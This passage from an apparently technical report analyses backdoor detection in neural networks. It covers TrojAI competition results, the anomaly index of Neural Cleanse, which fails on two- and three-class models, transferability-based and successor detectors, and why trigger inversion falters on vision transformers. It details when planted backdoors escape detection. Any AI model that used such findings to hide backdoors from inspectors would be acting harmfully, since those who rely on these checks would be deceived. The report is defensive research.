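The thresholds removed the detectors most likely to be sensitive to architecture or dataset. For example, a detector might separate clean and backdoored models perfectly on half of a round's architectures, but give every model from the other half the same low score it gives clean models. Neural Cleanse behaved similarly on several of the deep networks that Qiu and colleagues tested. Half of the backdoored models would score above all the clean ones, and the other half would tie with them. ROC-AUC counts a tie as half a success, so it would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 0.75. The usual threshold of 0.85 would exclude this detector, so the results would not show its dependence on architecture.

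Reese and colleagues also left out some rounds in which no detector did well. In the October 2024 round on language models, for example, every ROC-AUC was below 0.6.

The February 2023 round provides some evidence about the excluded detectors. Only the team involving Purdue met the usual thresholds, so Reese and colleagues relaxed them and added five weaker detectors from two other teams. The added detectors were about three times as sensitive as Purdue's across all properties. They were also sensitive to the images behind the objects, which had little effect on Purdue's detectors.

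Part of this difference follows arithmetically from the detectors' accuracy. If a detector judges 90 per cent of models correctly, even a tree that predicted perfectly which verdicts were correct would make predictions that differ from the 90 per cent average by only 18 points on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For a detector with 70 per cent accuracy, the figure would be 42 points. The weaker detector therefore has more than twice as much variation to divide among the properties, so its Shapley values will tend to be larger even if architecture accounts for the same share of its mistakes.

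The finding is still useful to someone with one of the best detectors, since low sensitivity to architecture and dataset is part of what makes a detector good. But it doesn't apply to detectors in general, and an inspector can't check whether a detector is one of the best without a set of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

### Trigger inversion pooled with weight analysis

Many of the detectors in the table don't invert triggers. Weight analysis instead looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the network's weights, usually with a classifier trained on reference models, which are known to be clean or backdoored. In the August 2022 round, only seven of the 70 detectors came from a team with a listed trigger-inversion result. The low sensitivity to architecture in that round is therefore weak evidence about trigger inversion.

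Pooling the two methods may make trigger inversion look worse than it is. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a weight-based detector that adds up selected weights, each multiplied by a learned factor. It doesn't need much reworking for new architectures, but it needs enough "representative training models". Reese and colleagues report that this approach had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.96 in August 2022, when the models had two architectures and one dataset. In February 2023, with three architectures and several datasets, no version scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. Purdue's trigger-inversion result fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. The triggers also changed between the two rounds, so architecture and dataset may not explain the whole difference, but trigger inversion clearly performed better in the more varied round.

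The best evidence on trigger inversion comes from the February 2021 and February 2023 rounds, because every detector that met the usual thresholds in those rounds came from a team with a listed trigger-inversion result. Both rounds support the claim that architecture and dataset have little effect. But this evidence comes from only 24 detectors built by two teams, which is a much narrower basis than the full table suggests, and many of those detectors were successive versions of the same design.

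### What a small average can hide

A property can have a small average shift and still cause serious trouble for a few models. Suppose that architecture is the only property that matters, that a share p of the models has a difficult architecture, and that accuracy is g percentage points lower on those models. The average shift is then

2p(1 − p)g

A shift of 2 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4 points if half of the models have the difficult architecture, but 21 points if 5 per cent have it.

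A rare factor can make detection much harder yet barely change the average, as one kind of trigger phrase did in January 2022. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were right in 84.8 per cent of cases without this kind of phrase and 65.6 per cent with it, a gap of 19 points. Since fewer than 6 per cent of the verdicts involved the phrase, the average shift was only 2.3 per cent, barely above the limit for insensitivity. An equally rare and difficult architecture could easily have gone unnoticed in the rounds where the only published result is "at most 2 per cent".

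The exact figures for February 2021 make this less likely. If a difficult architecture made up 5 per cent of the models, a shift of 0.54 per cent would correspond to a gap of about 6 points, which is not trivial but is far from a collapse. An average over several detectors can also hide differences between them. In September 2022, some teams' accuracy varied markedly with architecture even though the overall effect was small.

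The trees may also understate the effect of architecture, because they include properties that architecture can influence, such as the model's accuracy and the number of epochs it needed. If one type of network trains faster and its backdoors are harder to find as a result, a tree may attribute the difficulty to the number of epochs. That would be reasonable for studying the mechanism, but an inspector judging a particular kind of network needs the total effect of its architecture, including any part that works through training.

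It is also unclear how well the trees imitate the detectors. Reese and colleagues report F1 scores of 95 to 97 per cent for the rounds in the table. The F1 score combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. If a positive is a correct verdict by the detector, a high score is easy to achieve. In April 2021 the detectors were right about 88 per cent of the time, so a tree that always predicted a correct verdict would have scored 94 per cent, and the actual trees scored 95. The gap was wider in January 2022, at 97 per cent against 91. The scoring data also seem to include models that the trees had learned from, which a large enough tree can memorise.

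The small number of models is a further limit, though perhaps a less serious one than it appears. The properties in the February 2021 round could combine in around 900 million ways, and the analysis covered about 300 models. If the sample is balanced, a few hundred models can give a fair idea of the average effect of architecture, but a much poorer idea of the effect of particular combinations. With eight architectures and four datasets, for example, 288 models would mean only nine per pairing, about half of them backdoored. A detector that failed on a single pairing would lose little overall accuracy, and a tree would have few examples to learn the pattern from. More models would help, but even a simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train on an A100 GPU.

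### How different the models were

Whether a small effect is reassuring depends on how much the architectures and datasets differed. NIST's *Round 4 Test Dataset*, the official record of the hidden models from February 2021, describes images of invented traffic signs placed on photographs of road scenes. The "background image dataset" is the source of those photographs, so changing it puts a different road scene behind the same kind of sign. Qiu and colleagues made a much larger change in their experiments, from traffic signs to animals and vehicles.

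The February 2023 round is a stronger test in this respect. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists two kinds of images for that round: artificial images built from street scenes, and images from DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs. Purdue's detectors still showed little sensitivity to the dataset. But all the models had the same task, finding objects in a picture, and Purdue had designed its detector specifically for it.

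TrojAI's evaluators also prepared the models in a way that made detection easier. According to NIST's records, the February 2021 models all went through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes made to fool it. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators wanted the models to be as accurate and resistant as was reasonable, so that backdoors would stand out from ordinary weaknesses. Those weaknesses are a likely reason a detector would behave differently on two clean networks. An inspector who downloads a model from a public repository can't assume that its maker took the same precautions. The networks on which Neural Cleanse raised false alarms may well have had more of these weaknesses.

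### Settings the teams had prepared for

The teams knew a good deal about the hidden models in advance. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes 1,008 training models for February 2021, also with a variety of architectures and invented traffic signs. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators released such models so that teams could design and test their detectors. A team could use the training models to find out that its detector failed on one architecture, then fix it before submission.

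Trigger inversion also uses reference models, although the search for triggers doesn't need them. SRI's TopoTrigger first searches for several small, compact patches that change the network's output. It then measures their shape, colour and effect, and passes these measurements to a second neural network, trained on reference models, that classifies the first as backdoored or clean. Reese and colleagues report that the second network's accuracy rose by about 10 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models. If an architecture produces unusual patches, TopoTrigger's classification will depend on whether the reference models included similar cases.

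The number of reference models doesn't fully explain why the shifts were small. The evaluators deliberately released fewer of them as the programme went on, and the shifts remained small in the later rounds in the table, which had between 48 and 210 each. The figure of 48, from April 2021, somewhat understates what the teams had, because 1,656 models for the same task had come out a month earlier. Even so, good detectors evidently did not need a thousand examples. In all these rounds, however, the teams could practise on models from the same family as the hidden ones.

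This is the main reason TrojAI's results can differ so much from those of Qiu and colleagues. TrojAI measured how evenly a detector performed across architectures and datasets its developers had prepared for. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on networks its developers had not tried. A detector can do well in the first test and badly in the second. TrojAI's results are the better guide for an inspector who has many reference models similar to the suspect one. An inspector with a single unfamiliar network and no reference models is in much the same position as Qiu and colleagues.

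A direct test would remove every reference model with a particular architecture or dataset, let the teams prepare with the rest, and then measure accuracy on the architecture or dataset they had not seen. The programme came closest to this when the evaluators ran detectors from some image rounds on models from other rounds, and many of the detectors did clearly worse outside their own round. Reese and colleagues also tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, which included vision transformers as well as more traditional networks, but an update to PyTorch, the software library behind the models, left the older detectors unable to load the new files.

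## The number of classes

In TrojAI's February 2021 round, the number of classes affected detectors about ten times as much as architecture did. Reese and colleagues report that it shifted accuracy by 5.4 per cent. For Neural Cleanse, part of this dependence comes from how the anomaly index is calculated. The index compares the smallest trigger norm with the norms of all the classes, so the number of classes affects the result even when the search for triggers works perfectly.

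### Two classes

A two-class network produces two trigger norms, a smaller one a and a larger one b. Their median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both norms lie (b − a)/2 away from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The anomaly index is therefore

[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The norms cancel out. A network with norms of 5 and 500 has the same index as one with norms of 99 and 100. (If the two norms are exactly equal, the index is 0/0 and has no value.)

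Qiu and colleagues published this proof and concluded that Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model, because 0.67 is below the threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since all two-class models score 0.67 and any threshold would either pass or flag them all. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.5.

Two-class tasks are common. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give sentiment classification and disease diagnosis as examples. The trigger search itself can still succeed on such tasks. Across two-class networks trained on the same image dataset, they found that target classes mostly had distinctly smaller trigger norms than other classes, a difference the index discards.

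### Three classes

Qiu and colleagues add that Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to tasks with few classes, but they prove this only for two classes. The three-class calculation that follows is original to this report.

Let the norms be a, b and c in rising order. The median is b, and the distances from it are b − a, 0 and c − b. The median of these distances is the smaller of the two gaps, so

anomaly index = (b − a) / (1.4826 × min(b − a, c − b))

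If the lower gap, b − a, is the smaller one, the index is 0.67 again. The index exceeds 2 only if the lower gap is more than 2.97 times the upper gap, so the verdict depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

This rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. A clean network with norms of 50, 56 and 57 has gaps of 6 and 1, so its index is 4.0 and the detector flags it. A backdoored network with norms of 5, 60 and 90 has gaps of 55 and 30, so its index is 1.2 and the detector passes it, although the target's norm is a twelfth of the next one. Even if the trigger's norm were close to zero, the detector would catch it only if the larger clean norm was less than 1.34 times the smaller one.

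False alarms would also be frequent. If a clean network's three norms are independent draws from a uniform distribution, the middle norm is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. The index exceeds 2 when the middle norm falls in roughly the top quarter of that range, which has a probability of 25.2 per cent. The probability is 23 per cent for a normal distribution, 14 per cent for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of large values, and 40 per cent for the mirror image of the exponential.

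### Many classes

With many classes, the median and MAD are much more stable, but there are more chances for one clean class to have an unusually small norm. If clean norms were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3 per cent chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance that at least one of K classes does so is

1 − 0.977^K

The formula gives a false-alarm probability of 21 per cent for 10 classes, 63 per cent for 43 and 90 per cent for 100. It assumes that the true median and spread are known. With few classes, the detector has to estimate both from a handful of norms, which makes false alarms more likely. For three classes, the formula gives 7 per cent, while the exact figure for a normal distribution is 23 per cent.

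Real norms are not normally distributed. Wang and colleagues note that they cannot be negative and have an asymmetric distribution. Because norms cannot fall below zero, the index of a small norm can never exceed the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If clean norms followed an exponential distribution, this limit would be about 0.97. Even a network with thousands of classes would then never cause a false alarm, but the detector would also miss every backdoor, because the same limit applies to a planted trigger's norm. The norms are also not independent, since they all come from one network and similar classes may have similar norms. A hundred classes may therefore give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a false alarm.

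All five clean networks in the *Neural Cleanse* paper had an anomaly index below 2. If the norms were independent and normally distributed, the chance of an index that low would be less than one in a trillion for the network with 1,283 classes alone, which confirms that the normal distribution is a poor fit.

In the backdoored version of that network, by contrast, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 clean classes, not far from the 29 expected if the norms were normally distributed. So the distribution of norms can change considerably between two networks with the same architecture and task, and five clean networks are too few to establish that false alarms are rare.

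Later experiments found many more false alarms. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested Neural Cleanse on 30 clean models for each of three datasets and ten for TinyImageNet. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) also tested it on clean models, including ten trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares the false-alarm rates from these two papers and from Yang and colleagues with the rates expected from normally distributed norms. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

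| Dataset | Classes | Expected for normal norms | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | Xiang, Xiong and Li | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 43% | 40% | 28% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 21% | – | 10% | – |
| TinyImageNet subset | 40 | 60% | – | – | 90% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 33% | 10% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 47% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | 70% | – | – |

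The highest rates in the fourth column are for the datasets with the most classes, but the rates rise much less steeply than the formula predicts. Class count also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Yang and colleagues found very different rates on GTSRB and TinyImageNet, with almost the same number of classes. Xiang, Xiong and Li found a rate four times as high on CIFAR-10 as on Imagenette, though both have ten classes. The networks also differed between datasets. Wang, Xiang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of rival detectors to improve their performance, so the figures for those detectors may not be for a threshold of exactly 2.

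### Raising the threshold with the class count

The obvious correction is to demand a higher index when there are more classes. For N clean values from a normal distribution, Xiang, Xiong and Li choose the threshold θ that the largest value has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding:

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For Neural Cleanse, which has one norm per class, the formula gives a threshold of 2.57 for 10 classes, 3.04 for 43, 3.28 for 100 and 3.94 for 1,283.

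Wang and colleagues report an index of 3.91 for the backdoored network with 1,283 faces, just below the corrected threshold. Using that threshold would have removed most or all of the network's 23 wrongly flagged classes, but the detector would also have missed the backdoor.

A higher threshold is not enough when some clean classes have very small triggers. Xiang, Xiong and Li's detector, UMD, inverts a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, or 90 triggers for a ten-class network. When they applied an outlier test directly to the sizes of these triggers, it flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, and changing the confidence level did not fix this. They attribute these false positives to natural triggers, which are more common when a pattern only has to move images from one class into another.

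### Class counts in TrojAI

In two later TrojAI rounds, detectors did worse on models with few classes. Reese and colleagues analysed 96 detectors from six teams in the image-classification round of September 2022. The detectors correctly classified 76 per cent of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87 per cent of models with more. In the object-detection round of February 2023, accuracy was 73 per cent for models with fewer than six classes and 83 per cent for the rest.

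The September 2022 gap is less certain than it looks. Reese and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the lower figure, which corresponds to about 2,800 separate classifications. But 96 detectors classified the same models, so those classifications cover only about 29 models. If the detectors tended to fail on the same models, the real margin could be as wide as 15 points, which is larger than the gap.

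It is also unclear how far the results apply to trigger inversion, because only nine of the 96 detectors came from the team involving Purdue, and others analysed weights. The February 2023 figures cover 2,684 verdicts, but the ten Purdue detectors that met the usual thresholds could have produced at most 1,850 verdicts on that round's 185 models. The figures must therefore include some of the weaker detectors that the evaluators added.

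Many of the detectors did not use the anomaly index, so it can't be the main reason for these gaps. For those that invert triggers, a more plausible explanation is that the triggers inverted for clean classes have smaller norms when there are fewer classes, so a planted trigger stands out less. Wang and colleagues gave this explanation for their limits on trigger size. The smaller norms would affect a detector with a fixed norm threshold as well as one that compares classes.

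The February 2021 round shows that having fewer classes does not always make detection harder. It included some models with 75 and 95 classes that the evaluators had made for another experiment. With these outliers excluded, the Purdue team's detectors were more sensitive to low class counts, while the SRI-led team's detectors were more sensitive to high ones. Reese and colleagues attributed this to the teams' methods, not to the difficulty of the models. In the May 2021 round on finding names in texts, the number of classes changed accuracy by no more than 2 per cent, though only two of the 16 detectors came from a team with a listed trigger-inversion result.

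### Judging each class on its own

A detector can avoid the problem by judging each class separately. ABS and K-Arm do this, but they need a threshold that suits the models under inspection. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis wanted a threshold that would work without reference models, so they replaced trigger size with a proportion.

Suppose that an inspector wants to know whether class 1 of a two-class network is the target of a backdoor. Their method works as follows:

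1. Take a set of clean images from class 0.
2. For one of these images, search for the smallest change that makes the network assign it to class 1.
3. Apply the same change to the other images and record which of them also move to class 1.
4. Repeat the search from new random starting points, adding any newly flipped images to the record, until four searches in a row add none.
5. Do the same for every image and average the shares of other images flipped.

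This average is the expected transferability, or ET. In a clean network, the smallest change for an image is usually specific to that image and has little effect on the others. In a backdoored network, the smallest change is often close to the planted trigger, which works on nearly every image. The method reports a backdoor if ET exceeds ½. It then repeats the test with the two classes swapped.

The threshold of ½ comes from considering pairs of images. Let M be the probability that each image's change also flips the other image, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining pairs, the change transfers in one direction only, so these pairs count half:

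ET = M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N)

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. If M is 0.6 and N is 0.1, ET is 0.75. If M is 0.05 and N is 0.8, it is about 0.13.

This identity holds for any network, but it doesn't guarantee that clean networks stay below ½. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis prove that M approaches zero in a clean network as the search gets closer to the true smallest change, and that ET equals 1 if a trigger works on every image and is small enough. But for an ordinary clean network, they rely on observing that N is usually above ½. To support this, they took 50 pairs of images for each of six clean networks. For most pairs, flipping both images with one change required a larger change than flipping either alone.

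The proof of the ½ limit on ET for clean networks covers only a simplified model of classification, and even there a clean network can reach the limit. For example, if images differ only in the strength of a single feature, the change that flips a strong example also flips every weaker one, but not the other way round. Every pair then transfers in only one direction, so ET is ½. The theory explains why ½ is a natural dividing line, but only experiments can show how far real networks are from it.

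### How well the two-class test works

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis created 145 two-class tasks from pairs of classes in six image datasets, including all 45 possible pairs from CIFAR-10. They used 20 clean images per class and kept the threshold at ½ throughout. The table gives the results for the version that searches for patches the same way Neural Cleanse does. A detection counts only if the method also identified every target class, and in many of these models both classes were targets.

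| Source of the two classes | Network | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 | – | 18 of 20 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | – | 19 of 20 |

In total, the method detected 103 of 105 backdoored models and raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean ones. A second version, which searches for faint patterns added to the image, detected 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. An inspector who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run both versions and would get at least the first one's 14 false alarms.

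This is a large improvement on a detector that can never flag a two-class model. The main reservation is that all the tasks came from standard image collections, where two classes, such as cats and lorries, may have little in common. In disease diagnosis, the two classes may differ only in a small detail, so one small change might change the predicted class of many clean images, which would raise ET even without a backdoor.

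The same test extends to more classes if the inspector treats all the classes except the suspected target as one group. It also works when one network has several backdoors, which can defeat Neural Cleanse. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested it on networks with one, two and three backdoors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The highest ET of any class ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 in the nine backdoored networks and was at most 0.27 in the three clean ones. They tested only twelve networks, however, and the highest clean value came from CIFAR-100, which had the most classes. The inspector still takes the maximum over all classes, so having many classes could cause false alarms here too, although only a class whose own ET exceeded ½ would trigger one.

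### Successors that compare classes again

Later detectors by some of the same researchers kept parts of this approach but went back to comparing classes. UMD combines transferability with an idea from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), which looks for a small change that makes the classifier mistake one particular class for another. Working with pairs of classes gives many more values to compare, 1,806 instead of 43 for the traffic signs.

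UMD tests whether the trigger for one pair also works on other pairs, then selects a group of pairs whose triggers work well within the group but poorly outside it. It compares trigger sizes only after selecting this group, by checking whether the group's median size is much smaller than the sizes for the remaining pairs. Because it uses the group's median, a single natural trigger has little effect. UMD estimates the baseline median and MAD from the remaining pairs alone, so that planted triggers cannot distort them, and uses the threshold that rises with N.

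Xiang, Xiong and Li report that UMD correctly classified 90 per cent of clean models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 80 per cent on Imagenette. It detected 90 to 95 per cent of ordinary backdoors with a single target class. Neural Cleanse detected 55 to 85 per cent of the same backdoors, but half of them used a faint pattern over the image instead of the patch that Neural Cleanse was designed to detect. UMD's false-alarm rates of 10 to 20 per cent are above the intended 5 per cent, which may be due to natural triggers, the assumption of a normal distribution, or the small number of clean models.

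MM-BD does not invert triggers. For each class, it searches for an input that gives that class the largest possible lead over all the others in the network's raw scores. A backdoor tends to make this lead unusually large for the target class. MM-BD fits a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and can be asymmetric, to the leads of all classes except the largest. It then calculates

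p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where r is the largest lead and H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below it. MM-BD reports a backdoor if p is less than 0.05. If H(r) is 0.999, for example, p is 0.9 per cent with ten classes and 9.4 per cent with 100, so the same outlier leads to an alarm only in the smaller network.

With this correction, false alarms did not increase with the number of classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that MM-BD passed 87 per cent of clean models with 10 classes, 90 per cent with 43, and all of those with 100 or 200. Neural Cleanse passed between 30 and 67 per cent of the same models. The two detectors measure different things, so the correction for class count may not account for the whole improvement.

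Neither successor solves the two-class problem. A two-class network has only two class pairs, so UMD would have no pairs left for its baseline, and MM-BD would have to fit a distribution to a single value.

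## Network depth and type

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed to separate clean from backdoored models on every network with more than 100 layers. Either the planted trigger is somehow hidden in deep networks, or the optimiser fails to find it.

The inequality behind Neural Cleanse rules out one version of the first explanation, because the planted triggers worked on nearly every image, so a patch no larger than the trigger must exist however deep the network is. The detector could still miss the backdoor if the optimiser stops at a larger patch, or if the clean classes have patches just as small, so that the target class doesn't stand out. A better optimiser would solve the first problem but could make the second worse, because it would also find smaller patches for the clean classes.

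### A picture of the target class

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a failed Neural Cleanse search on a CIFAR-10 network. The search returned an airplane-like pattern that nobody had planted but that made the network classify nearly every image as an airplane. Liu and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure when their search returned a wing-like shape instead of the planted yellow rectangle.

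The search adjusts the patch in small steps and continues only while each step reduces the loss. A network that has learned to recognise airplanes responds to even a faint outline of one, so drawing a little more of the outline helps from the start. A planted patch, however, may have little effect until several of its pixels have roughly the right colours. Once the outline makes the network classify most images as airplanes, erasing any part of it increases the loss, so the search stays there. The outline is a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a very different pattern would do better.

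Lukas and Kerschbaum connect this failure with universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make an ordinary network misclassify most images. An attacker who looks for such a pattern optimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse, so "stuck in a local minimum" is a slightly misleading description of some failures. The optimiser has failed only if the airplane pattern is larger than the planted patch. If the two are equally small, the optimiser has worked correctly, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

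### Searching without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace the optimiser's failures to the way Neural Cleanse describes a patch. Its formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d, multiplies the mask m by the pattern d, and the search has to adjust both at once. The effect of a small change in each is

∂x′/∂d = m and ∂x′/∂m = d − x

If a pixel's mask value has fallen to 0.02, changing the pattern's colour there has only 2 per cent of the effect it would have under a full mask. The search can therefore shut off a pixel because its colour is wrong at that moment, and then get almost no information about which colour would be right. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around the best solution and found several dips where a search could get stuck.

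The mask also tends to spread thinly over much of the image. On a clean 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues searched for a natural trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. The trigger that Neural Cleanse found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and flipped 66 per cent of the images. The L1 norm doesn't distinguish such a mask from a small, solid one, since 700 pixels with a mask value of 0.05 have the same norm as a solid patch of 35 pixels.

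Their replacement has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two variables, p for brightening and n for darkening:

x′ = clip(x + 255·½(tanh p + 1) − 255·½(tanh n + 1))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range from 0 to 255. The first change is less than one brightness level when p is −3 and 254 levels when p is 3. A pixel can therefore settle at almost no change or almost full change, and can still move back if the rest of the patch changes. If a single tanh covered both directions, "no change" would lie on the steep middle of the curve, where the search is unlikely to settle. A second term in the loss sums the changes over all pixels, using a tanh stretched tenfold to give a gentler slope.

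For the same plane-to-dog trigger, the new search found a 39-pixel trigger that flipped 83 per cent of the images. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its triggers flipped 78 per cent of images on average, compared with 66 per cent for Neural Cleanse. When Tao and colleagues cut the Neural Cleanse triggers down to the same number of pixels, those triggers flipped 40 per cent on average. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the new triggers covered between 432 and 822 pixels, while those from Neural Cleanse covered more than 25,000, about half of the image. The new search was also about twice as fast.

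These comparisons used clean networks, so they show better optimisation but not better detection. Tao and colleagues tested detection on four public networks they downloaded with WaNet backdoors, which slightly warp the image instead of adding a patch. The Neural Cleanse search gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the detection threshold of 2, so it missed all four backdoors. The new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15 and detected all four. Both searches were tested on the same networks, so depth and type can't explain the different results. All four networks had backdoors, so this comparison doesn't show how often the new search raises false alarms.

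The gain was much smaller on TrojAI models. Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and tested it on 300 models from the second to fourth rounds. K-Arm's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points from just under 90 per cent, so the new search removed about a fifth of its errors. It did find smaller patches, and the inverted trigger shrank from 381 pixels to 86 in one example and from 616 to 351 in another. Most of K-Arm's remaining errors evidently had some other cause, or needed a different improvement to the search. Because the 300 models had a variety of architectures, the overall gain doesn't show whether deeper networks benefited more.

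The network seems to have some influence on the search. Tao and colleagues also had a simpler formula that replaced the tanh functions in x′ with straight lines. It worked just as well for natural triggers in clean networks, but they needed the smoother tanh formula to recover planted triggers. They speculate that a network trained on poisoned data has a more complicated decision boundary, which makes the search harder. If so, a search fails partly because of the shape of that boundary, even when a better optimiser can succeed.

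### Comparison with a repaired copy

Lukas and Kerschbaum mostly keep the optimiser but change what it searches for. Their detector, Calibrated Trigger Inversion, first copies the suspect network and tries to remove any backdoor from the copy by training it on a small set of trusted images. The training aims to keep the copy's classifications correct and its weights close to the original's, while making its internal representation of the images as different as possible from the original's.

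For each class c, the detector then looks for a pattern T that minimises

ℓ(c, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f*(x + T))

where f is the suspect network, f* is the repaired copy and y is the correct label of image x. The first term rewards patterns that make the suspect answer c. The second rewards patterns that leave the copy's answer correct. A picture of an airplane does badly on the second term because it fools both networks. A planted trigger does well on both if the repair has worked.

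The anomaly score compares how often the pattern fools the suspect with how the repaired copy responds to it, and doesn't use the pattern's size at all. (The published formula subtracts the copy's accuracy from the suspect's error rate. This would give a perfect planted trigger a score near zero, so it probably contains a sign error.)

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested the method with a patch that covered less than 1 per cent of the image. The method did better than Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images they tried. On CIFAR-10, with 50 poisoned images and an attack success rate of 100 per cent, its ROC-AUC was 0.76. On ImageNet, with 4,000 poisoned images and an attack success rate of 97 per cent, it was 0.97. So calibration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since 0.76 is a mediocre ROC-AUC for a simple patch that always works.

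The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results are both for ResNet-18, so the number of layers can't explain the difference between them. The datasets differ in image size and number of classes. Lukas and Kerschbaum also trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch on poisoned data but fine-tuned clean models for ImageNet, and they trained far fewer ImageNet models, only three for each number of poisoned images.

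They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, in a version that uses a vision transformer for images. The detector reliably detected the backdoor, although the repair often failed to remove it. They conclude that backdoors are easier to detect in larger models trained on larger datasets, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found for depth. In their tests, Neural Cleanse also often detected backdoors in larger models without recovering the exact trigger. In smaller models, it often missed the backdoor but reproduced the trigger well when it succeeded. Model size, dataset and training method all changed together, so these results aren't good evidence that size helps, but they do count against the idea that a large network makes trigger inversion fail.

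### Convolution and self-attention

Qiu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine the results layer by layer. Vision transformers instead use self-attention, in which the network calculates how much each square of the image should draw on every other square. *We must protect the Transformers* (Raj, Roy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Neural Cleanse still works on these networks.

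They planted backdoors in six types of network on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Two were purely convolutional, two (ViT and DeiT) relied on self-attention, and they classed the other two, ConViT and the Compact Transformer, as hybrids. Every backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 96 per cent. The table gives the anomaly index for each backdoored network, or shows that Neural Cleanse picked the wrong target class.

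| Network | Type | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network | convolution | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | convolution | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| DeiT | self-attention | wrong class | 1.31 |
| ViT | self-attention | wrong class | 1.71 |

At the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse detected all eight backdoors in the convolutional and hybrid networks and none of the four in ViT and DeiT. On GTSRB, it chose the wrong class for ViT by a small margin, with a norm of 0.81 for the true target and 0.819 for the chosen class.

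This is a clear pattern, but the mere presence of self-attention can't be the cause, because both hybrids have it too. The grouping is also uncertain, because Raj and colleagues call ConViT a pure self-attention model in their abstract and introduction but a hybrid in their methods. If the first description is right, Neural Cleanse succeeded on one of the three self-attention designs. They report only one index for each pairing of network and dataset, so chance could account for some of the results. They report none for clean networks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

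Their most useful evidence comes from dividing each search run into three equal phases and recording the smallest norm for every class at the end of each phase. In the six-layer network, the target class already had by far the smallest norm after the first phase. The hybrids took longer, and ViT and DeiT were slower still. At the end of the run, several classes in ViT and DeiT had very small norms, some smaller than the target's.

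The search may have been too short for the target's norm to fall below the others, or the clean classes of these networks may have very small natural triggers, in which case more time would not have helped. Raj and colleagues didn't run a longer search, which would have been the obvious way to tell which explanation is right.

Raj and colleagues also compared the neurons that responded most strongly to the original trigger with those that responded most strongly to the inverted one. Of the top 1,000 neurons, 61 per cent were the same in the six-layer network and 42 per cent in ResNet-18, but only 19 to 24 per cent in the other four networks. They treat the low overlap as a reason for the failures on self-attention models, but it was just as low in the hybrids, where Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor. An inverted trigger evidently doesn't have to activate the same neurons as the original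 to reveal a backdoor.

They suggest that a detector for vision transformers should search over the squares that the network processes instead of individual pixels. They argue that a trigger may be spread over several squares, making it harder to recover pixel by pixel. As preliminary support, they report that the distance between the inverted trigger and the original was 0.014 in a convolutional network and 0.023 in ViT. The search therefore recovered the trigger less accurately in ViT, but this doesn't show that the squares were the reason. They didn't build a detector that searches over squares, so the idea remains untested.

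### Newer results on large networks

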